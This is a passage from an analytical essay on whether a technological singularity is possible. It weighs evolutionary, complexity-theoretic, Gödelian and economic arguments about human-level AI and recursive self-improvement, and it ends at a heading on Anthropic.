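Nobody can run such a program because chess has too many possible games, about 10¹²⁰ by the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate. A computer that examined a billion billion games a second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The obstacle is the amount of computation, not the complexity of the program. Yampolskiy cites checkers, a smaller game, as one that researchers have already solved. He adds that once a program plays a game perfectly, greater intelligence cannot improve its play.

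High complexity does not guarantee ability either. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky notes that a mind could raise its Kolmogorov complexity by swallowing "a bucket of random bits", which would not help it solve anything. He also imagines a program that simulates the evolution of an enormous number of organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner would have no more Kolmogorov complexity than the program, but it could be far more capable than the first organisms.

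### What computation and outside data add

The standard measures of information ignore how long a calculation takes. By these measures, DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, created no new information, because its code and the rules of chess already determined the result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this as a paradox, since AlphaZero plainly produced new insights into the game. The paper argues that, for anyone with limited computing power, a description of the algorithm is different from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. Someone who has only the code must do the calculation before they can use those insights.

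Computation therefore helps any real maker by turning hidden consequences of the starting material into usable knowledge. It cannot add facts that the starting material leaves open. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but not which opening a particular opponent prefers. To learn that, a program has to look at the opponent's games.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction: more computation gives better access to what fixed data imply, while observation and experiment add new information. According to its subtitle, a singularity is not near without a different kind of software, one that builds symbolic models. But the paper also warns that people sometimes conclude more from the information argument than it supports, since two learners can obey the same limit and differ greatly in what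 they discover.

A language model might improve by training on material it generates itself. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) divides the information in such material into a part that the model can learn, given its size and computing time, and a part that looks random to it. The paper argues that the model keeps improving only if the process supplies more of the learnable part. Generating more text is therefore not enough, and a model could exhaust what it can learn from its own output.

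The limit on closed systems does not apply to the AI that companies build. Developers train models on enormous collections of human writing, and a model that can run programs or order laboratory tests gets new information from the results.

### The evolutionary argument

Evolution is the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and it had no intelligence of its own to begin with. Chalmers uses this in his second argument for human-level AI:

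1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, humans can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers argues that there will be human-level AI before long unless something prevents it. He notes that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so in principle they should be able to produce it much faster.

An opponent could reply that evolution needed either an enormously complex history that people can never duplicate or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by rewording both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, and anyone who appeals to extraordinary luck has to deny the first.

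Evolution may have produced intelligent life on Earth by luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, the people on that planet would find that evolution had produced them. The fact that it happened on Earth therefore does not show that it was likely.

Evolution also used a vast number of trials. *Complexity and Intelligence* mentions an estimate that 10⁴⁴ creatures have lived on Earth. The fastest supercomputers carry out roughly a billion billion operations a second. At one operation per creature, a computer that fast would need 10²⁶ seconds, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. Simulating even a bacterium takes far more than one operation, so nobody will produce AI by rerunning the whole of evolution.

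But engineers would not need to repeat most of those trials. Most of the creatures were microbes, and natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, of which intelligence was seldom one. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and start from designs that already work. Training is also more efficient than random mutation, because it calculates which way to adjust each parameter. It is uncertain how much work these advantages save, so the evolutionary argument is better evidence that human-level AI is possible than that it will come soon.

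Evolution has produced intelligence only up to the human level, and a singularity requires machines that go beyond that. But evolution worked under limits that do not apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain has to run on about 20 watts, while a computer can fill a building and use as much power as a town.

Evolution also raises a problem for the argument that a mind cannot make something smarter than itself. If a process with no mind can produce minds, it is not clear why adding a mind to the process would prevent it from producing smarter ones.

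### Whether the human level is special

In many accounts of the singularity, rapid self-improvement begins soon after machines reach human-level intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, asks why the human level should be the tipping point. Human intelligence is one region on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and it is unclear whether a machine would have to match the average human or the cleverest who ever lived.

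One answer is that humans are special because only they are intelligent enough to design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this "supposes its conclusion", because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to build an AI that can start a singularity, which is what its advocates are trying to prove. People might not be intelligent enough to build a superhuman AI, or they might build one that is still not intelligent enough to set off runaway growth.

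In 2016 Walsh predicted that people would build superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, though he thought they might have to program much of it painfully themselves. Like Chollet, he doubts that this AI would lead to the chain of improvements that others expect.

Yampolskiy replied that the human level is special because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person following rules, with unlimited time and paper, can compute the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. Humans would therefore match Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other. Yampolskiy notes that experts still disagree about whether the thesis is provable.

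Even if the thesis is true, this is a weak reply to Walsh. Very simple computers are also universal if they have unlimited memory. A 1970s home computer with unlimited storage could in principle run any program that exists today, but it would not start designing better computers. Universality means that a machine can run the right program if someone supplies it, but Walsh asks whether people can find that program. Yampolskiy concedes elsewhere in his paper that nobody knows how much intelligence recursive self-improvement requires to begin, and that a system below the human level might be enough.

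A better reason to use humans as the benchmark is that humans currently design AI. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence begins with a machine more intelligent than its creator, so the relevant level is the creator's, whoever that is. This answers the charge that the benchmark is arbitrary, but Walsh is still right that it cannot show that people can take the first step of building such a machine. It also makes that step larger than "human-level" suggests, because the machine has to outdo the whole companies that design AI rather than individual people.

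## Whether mathematics rules out human-level AI

A mathematical proof can show that a task is impossible, which slow progress cannot do. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Faster computers and cleverer programmers cannot change that. If someone proved a similar result about human-level AI, the incapacity argument would hold in its strongest sense, however impressive recent AI systems might seem.

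Several writers claim to have shown mathematically that human-level AI is impossible. But a proof only establishes what follows from its assumptions, and those assumptions may not describe what engineers are trying to do. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed dozens of theorems about the limits of AI and found that some were too specific, or relied too much on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

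### The Ingenia theorem

The most formal attempt to show that mathematics rules out human-level AI is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they claim to prove that nobody can find one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

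The proof uses ideas from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is tractable if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ instead, the same input size requires about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

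Some problems, such as sudoku puzzles, have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Computer scientists call the class of easily checked problems NP and the class of easily solved ones P. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient way to solve it would provide an efficient way to solve everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved efficiently, or P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

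Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ contains those that a person might show in that situation. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and human responses, and has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

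Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would do so, and ε(n) is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time might be good enough. Ingenia's method has to find such a program only with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n.

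Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To show that it is intractable, they argue that anyone who could solve it efficiently could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone provides examples that each pair a string of n digits with an answer, 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

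- Some efficient program of at most a given size always gives the right answer.
- No program of that size does noticeably better than guessing.

The task is to work out which is true. In the second case, a program may still beat guessing by up to 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and c = ½, that margin is less than 1 in 10³⁰, too small for any practical test to detect.

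Now suppose that Ingenia has an efficient method, M, for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviour, and run M on the examples to get a program.
2. Test the program on new examples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

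If a perfect program exists, some runs of M should produce a program that beats guessing. Even if only 1% of runs succeeded, the probability that 500 runs would all fail is less than 1%. If no program beats guessing, M cannot find one that does. Ingenia would therefore almost always get the right answer, and M would solve an intractable problem efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist.

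"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations. It also claims that existing systems miss even the theorem's very low standard, which is hard to reconcile with language models. Among 50,000 possible next pieces of text, a random choice will rarely be one that a person might have written, while a trained model's choice usually will be.

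### Whose behaviour the proof describes

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof switches kinds of data. AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that an efficient program could sample. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those examples. Ingenia could not then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach a contradiction.

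The proof shows that no method can efficiently learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

He also shows that the same reasoning would lead to false conclusions. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even imply that a computer cannot efficiently learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels.

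Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, a famous NP-hard problem. Suppose a host has to choose dinner guests according to a list of rules, such as "invite Anna, Ben or Carla" and "leave out Ben or Dev". Checking a guest list is easy, but finding one that satisfies all the rules may require trying a huge number of combinations.

If no rule mentions more than two people, however, the problem is an easy one called 2-SAT. Suppose the host must invite Anna or Ben. If the host leaves Anna out, Ben has to come, and this may settle whether to invite someone else, and so on. If these consequences contradict one another, the host goes back and invites Anna. Otherwise, the host can keep all of those decisions and move on to the remaining guests. If the rule is instead to invite Anna, Ben or Carla, leaving Anna out still leaves a choice between Ben and Carla, so the host may have to guess.

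A particular list of rules may therefore be easy even though SAT is hard in general. Similarly, some data are impossible to learn from efficiently, but human behaviour may not be. It has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people mostly write in sentences.

Neural networks also show the gap between the worst case and ordinary cases. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with only three units can classify a given set of examples correctly. Yet engineers successfully train networks with billions of parameters, because the examples they care about are not the hardest ones possible. The theorem is still a reason to temper optimism, since training is not guaranteed to find good parameters even when they exist.

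Computers have become good at solving many ordinary cases of problems that are hard in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, says that AI and other advances have brought most of the good consequences that P = NP would have, while secret codes remain unbroken. Codes stay secure partly because cryptographers choose hard cases.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

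One answer to Guerzhoy, which he attributes to both the paper and its first author, Iris van Rooij, is that the data in the proof cannot be completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to generate them. But such a program can still generate much that nobody would do or say, including streams of meaningless symbols, so the restriction does not make the examples resemble human behaviour.

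Another possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow instructions. If a person can carry out any algorithm, human behaviour might include the hard cases that the proof needs, such as computing a cryptographic function designed to hide its input. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and do such calculations on paper. Learning may be much easier if the data include their intermediate steps, so the problem may be hard only because those steps were left out. It is also unclear why failure on such unusual tasks would prevent a machine from matching people at everything else they do.

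A successful repair would also have to account for the assumptions built into a learning method. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss, all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better on real problems if its assumptions suit them. Convolutional neural networks, for example, assume that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. These assumptions help with photographs but not with random dots. It is unknown whether engineers will find assumptions that suit all of human thought, but nobody has proved that they cannot.

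Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest remained critical of AI that year in an article about its use in psychology. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, van Rooij warned that researchers "can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code".

Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could efficiently produce a mind. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not imitate examples of human behaviour.

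Even if the theorem were sound, it would rule out only an efficient general method of learning to behave like a person from examples of what people do. An engineer who scanned a brain would have more information than those examples provide. The theorem also concerns resemblance to people rather than ability. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and a program that always chose moves no human would consider could beat every human player and still fail the theorem's test. A singularity needs machines that are very good at designing machines, whether or not they do it the way people would.

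### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much broader claim. They argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone a person, and they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. Their argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
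2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they argue that complex systems have properties that make every kind of model fail. For example, the behaviour of such a system may depend on its whole history, not just its last few steps. A woman's reply to a question might depend on something a friend told her twenty years ago. Averages over many conversations would lose that information, and more memory or faster processors would not restore it.

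They also argue that a singularity is impossible. In their view, a machine that set out to build a better one would have to persuade people to help, at least at first, and only a human-level AI could do that. If they are right, a less intelligent machine could not start the chain, which would close the gap in the incapacity argument. But companies already want to improve their AI systems, so a machine that was good at AI research would not have to persuade its developers to use it.

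Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that current mathematical methods are inadequate. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, points out that they describe language as beyond "any known type of mathematical model". Turing's proof about programs that stop, by contrast, covers every program that anyone could write.

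Landgrebe and Smith respond to this kind of objection in their book by arguing that modelling the mind would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that nothing of the sort is in sight. This forecast about future mathematics is a reason to expect the work to be difficult, but it does not prove that it is impossible. The same is true of their 2026 claim that human minds cannot create the necessary models.

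Rapaport also notices that their definition of a complex system comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a system counts as complex only if reliable predictions about it are impossible. In the textbook they rely on heavily, Stefan Thurner and colleagues describe complex systems as algorithmic and reject the view that nobody can ever understand them.

The second premise, that emulation requires prediction, is doubtful too. Landgrebe and Smith's examples of mathematical impossibility include an exact general solution for the motion of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. Yet space agencies calculate these motions step by step, accurately enough to land probes on other planets. People hold intelligent conversations without being able to predict what a particular person will say next, so a machine does not have to predict it either.

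Rapaport also doubts that human-level AI requires a full emulation. He thinks most AI researchers would be satisfied with a simulation that fell within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport observes that human drivers are not that reliable. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be useful even if it had some that a person would have avoided.

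Engineers can train a neural network without first writing equations for the mind, which seems to offer a way round the argument. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this by counting a trained network as a mathematical model, one that the computer derives from data. They argue that no such model will master conversation because nobody can collect a representative sample of human dialogue. Their argument therefore depends on how well machines can learn from limited data, which experiments can test, and not on a general result about mathematics. Language models already converse far better than the systems of 2023, when the book came out, although nobody has collected a representative sample.

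If the argument were sound, it would rule out nearly every route to a singularity through machines, including emulation, training and direct programming. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that people could engineer some other kind of complex system with a new form of intelligence. Biological enhancement of people is different because it starts with a working brain and does not require a mathematical model of one. Their claim about modelling also extends to other vertebrates, which makes it easier to test. A computer model of a larval zebrafish that behaved like the living fish, even in situations its makers had not tested beforehand, would be strong evidence against that claim.

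### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. They relied on the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which concerns systems of rules for proving statements about whole numbers. The argument runs:

1. Suppose that a computer program, F, can prove exactly those statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove.
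2. By Gödel's method, the mathematician can construct a statement, G, which is true exactly when F cannot prove G.
3. If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would then be inconsistent, because it would prove both a statement and its opposite.
4. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
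6. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning applies to any program that someone might propose in place of F, so no program could match the mathematician.

The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is that the fifth step does not follow. The reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Since F matches everything the mathematician can prove, this means showing that the mathematician's own reasoning is consistent.

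People do not seem able to prove that their own reasoning is sound. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he considered obviously true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own reasoning is sound. If people were machines that reasoned by such a system, they would be unable to prove it either.

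Penrose tried to avoid the objection in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians can trust their own methods without examining a program, and that this trust leads to a contradiction if they also suppose that they are a particular program. Chalmers replied in a 1995 review that the trust alone causes the contradiction, so anyone who reasons this way and claims to know that their own reasoning is sound will reach one, whether or not they are a machine.

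A computer program can make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it does not prevent a program from guessing that a statement is true, testing the guess and sometimes being wrong. Turing similarly said in 1947 that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent.

Even a sound version of the argument might have little bearing on whether a singularity is possible. It would show that for every program there is some truth of arithmetic that a person could establish and the program could not. A machine with that weakness could still design computers better than any engineer. The argument would rule out a singularity only if designing intelligent machines required the missing ability, and neither the theorem nor the argument shows that it does.

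Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no digital computer can reproduce, and he has looked for them in a future theory of quantum gravity. He allows that thinking might still be computation in some wider sense, as Guerzhoy (2026) notes. Chalmers replies that if the brain can exploit such a process, an artificial machine could too. Penrose's argument would therefore rule out a mind that runs on a digital computer, but not one built from other materials. Engineers would first have to discover the process, and there is no accepted evidence that it exists.

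### Whether the brain is computable

Nicolelis reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), he and Cicurel propose that the brain is partly digital and partly analogue. Neurons send spikes, which are either present or absent, but their activity also creates electromagnetic fields that vary continuously. They argue that these fields in turn affect the neurons and help coordinate them, and that a digital computer cannot reproduce the result because it works in separate steps.

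Electrical fields, which vary continuously, can influence neurons, though how much this contributes to thought is uncertain. But continuity alone does not prevent digital simulation. Sound is also continuous, and a compact disc stores it as 44,100 measurements a second, each with one of 65,536 values. Most listeners cannot hear the difference, and engineers can take finer measurements. Random movements of molecules also constantly disturb the brain's signals, and a detail much smaller than this noise cannot reliably carry information from one part of the brain to another.

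In pure mathematics, some continuous systems are not computable. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts in a state a computer can calculate and develops into one that no computer can calculate. But they had to construct the starting state very carefully, and nobody has shown that anything similar happens in a brain.

Nicolelis also appeals to Gödel, so that part of his case faces the same objection as Lucas's. If his claim about the brain were true, it would rule out exact digital emulation of the brain. It would rule out human-level AI on digital computers only if every form of human-level intelligence needed the same non-computable process. Chess programs already match some human abilities by very different means.

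Even then, engineers might build a machine out of living neurons, or out of artificial parts that produced the necessary fields. Such an analogue machine could be much harder to improve than a digital one. A company can copy a program in minutes and run it on faster processors, but it might have to grow or build each analogue machine separately. The physical process that made the machine intelligent might also limit how fast it could think.

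## Whether smarter-than-human AI would lead to a singularity

According to Good, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine was better than people at designing machines. Some critics accept that such a machine is possible but reject the explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he finds too little support for the rapid growth that others expect afterwards. Chalmers's argument relies on this growth to get from smarter-than-human AI to superintelligence. Each gain in intelligence would have to lead to another that is large enough and comes soon enough.

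### A model of the feedback

Suppose that machines do all the work of improving machines, and let I be the intelligence of the best one. A simple model of the feedback is

dI/dt = k·I^p

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how much a more intelligent machine speeds up further improvement. If p is 1, doubling the machine's intelligence doubles the speed of improvement. The same doubling makes improvement 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, and 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5.

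With k = 1 and a starting intelligence of 1, the solutions are:

- p = 0.5: I = (1 + t/2)²
- p = 1: I = eᵗ
- p = 1.5: I = 1/(1 − t/2)²

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

The three cases differ in how long each doubling takes. With p = 0.5, the first three doublings take 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 units of time, so each takes longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With p = 1.5, the first three take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 units, and infinitely many doublings fit into two units, as in the speed explosion.

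A singularity in Chalmers's core sense does not require p to be above 1, and the pace k matters as much as the exponent. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, but twenty years if it doubled every two years. Even with p = 0.5, growth slows but never stops, and intelligence reaches 1,000 after about 61 units of time, which is five years if a unit is a month and six centuries if it is a decade.

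The exponent p also depends on how one measures intelligence. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The middle column of the table would therefore look like steady progress on that scale, though it could look like an explosion on another. The exponent has a definite meaning only if the quantity being measured has natural units.

### Where the exponent comes from

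*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It defines software efficiency, A, by the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, A doubles. By one such measure, the computing power needed for training to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

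If S is the amount of research effort, the growth rate of software is

(dA/dt)/A = c·S^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but researchers often duplicate one another's work, so λ may be lower. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves and the easy ideas run out.

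As long as people do the research, S depends on how many of them a company hires. If AI systems do it, S grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing S with A and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the earlier model with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of research. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, p is 1.3. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.7, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

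The model greatly simplifies AI research by assuming that AI can do every part of it, that the researchers need only software, and that λ and β stay the same however advanced the software becomes. It has no upper limit on efficiency. It also treats ability as a single quantity, although real systems can be excellent at programming and poor at judging which experiment to run.

### Whether good ideas run out

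Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The first catches are easy, but the remaining fish are deeper and harder to fool. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips followed Moore's law, a doubling of capacity about every two years, but companies kept up this pace only by spending far more on research. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

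These figures show that β is above zero, but not that it is larger than λ. When a technology grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, which is an increase of roughly 3 million times, while research effort rose 18-fold. That gives

λ/β ≈ ln(3,000,000) / ln(18) ≈ 14.9 / 2.9 ≈ 5

Chips could not do chip research, so people had to supply the extra effort needed to keep improving them. If chips had been able to do this research in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, provided that AI's contribution to research keeps up with improvements in AI.

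Thorstad also warns against extending a fast trend indefinitely. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted world population growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad argues that it is extraordinary to claim that growth will be sustained on the scale of a singularity, so advocates need extraordinary evidence before anyone should consider it likely. He does not claim that such growth is physically impossible. Even if he is right about the burden of proof, his argument gives reason to doubt that a singularity will happen but does not show that people cannot create one, as the incapacity argument claims.

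In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science, for example, produces instruments and methods that help scientists make further discoveries, yet he judged that its progress had been roughly linear while the number of scientists grew exponentially. But a scientific discovery does not create more scientists. In the model, S grew because societies trained and paid more people, which takes decades. Software that could do research would add to S as soon as someone ran more copies.

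Walsh describes how a system could improve itself forever without getting far. Suppose a machine's first redesign raises its intelligence from 1 to 1.5, and each later redesign adds half as much as the previous one. Its intelligence then goes to 1.75, 1.875 and so on, but never passes 2. Designing new versions faster would only bring it to that limit sooner.

He also argues that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. His example, from 2016, was that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the methods for training them. The example is weaker now because AI systems have become good at programming, a large part of AI research. His wider point still applies to any part of research that they do poorly.

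One argument against a singularity comes from computational complexity. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a much faster computer can solve only slightly larger ones. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and the largest a computer can solve in a day is size 50, a computer a thousand times faster can solve one of size 60 in about the same time. This could limit even a superintelligence, but nobody has shown that designing better AI is a problem of this kind.

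### Experiments and computing power

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In a 2008 essay with that title, he argued that a superintelligence could not cure the diseases of ageing just by thinking about what scientists already know. It would need new data from living cells and bodies, and its intelligence would not make them grow or age faster. This is a strong argument against very rapid progress in medicine or in building chip factories. It is weaker for software, because experiments on AI systems run on computers.

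But computers are scarce too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If AI supplied a company with a million extra researchers but no extra computers, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whether this would stop a software-only explosion, in which software improves rapidly while the stock of computers stays fixed, depends on how well researchers can substitute for computing power. Suppose that S is research labour, E is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. A thousandfold increase in S, with E unchanged, would have very different effects under different formulas for total research output:

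| Relationship | Formula | Output when S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each is nearly useless without the other | 2/(1/S + 1/E) | just under 2 |
| Each partly makes up for the other | √(S·E) | about 32 |
| Either can replace the other | (S + E)/2 | about 500 |

In the first case, even infinitely many researchers could only double the output.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closest to reality in a 2025 paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and examined how the balance between staff and computing power shifted with the relative prices of the two. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should use much more of whichever becomes cheaper. One version of the analysis suggested that the two are good substitutes. A second version, which allowed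 for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, suggested that more of one helps little without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

Better software might also need more computing power before it becomes useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which a model's capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises. There is evidence that past software improvements helped large models more than small ones. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building large models. With fixed hardware,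 they might look for other methods.

There are several ways to work around a shortage of computers. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and a better researcher can choose more informative experiments or stop a failing one earlier. Companies can also earn more money from more capable AI and spend it on chips. But chips, power stations and data centres take time to build, so progress that depended on them would be slower than a software-only explosion.

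### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is λ/β in the model above. Software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so they took this as ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
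2. The effect of better software on AI capability. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and estimated this number at 6.5. At that rate, tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points.
3. The effect of capability on research, meaning the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. They had almost no direct evidence for this number.

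Progress therefore keeps accelerating on its own if one more point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that had no clear overall effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a more advanced model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, which is below the threshold. The economists think the engineers' answer was probably too high.

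The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency, counting every stage of development, grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the 9% estimate would drop to about 4%, below both thresholds. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

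Feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress much faster. With a product of 0.56, an improvement of 1 eventually leads to another of 0.56, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. Progress could therefore become more than twice as fast and then settle at the new pace, so a company that doubles its rate of progress has not necessarily started an intelligence explosion.

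### What has happened at Anthropic

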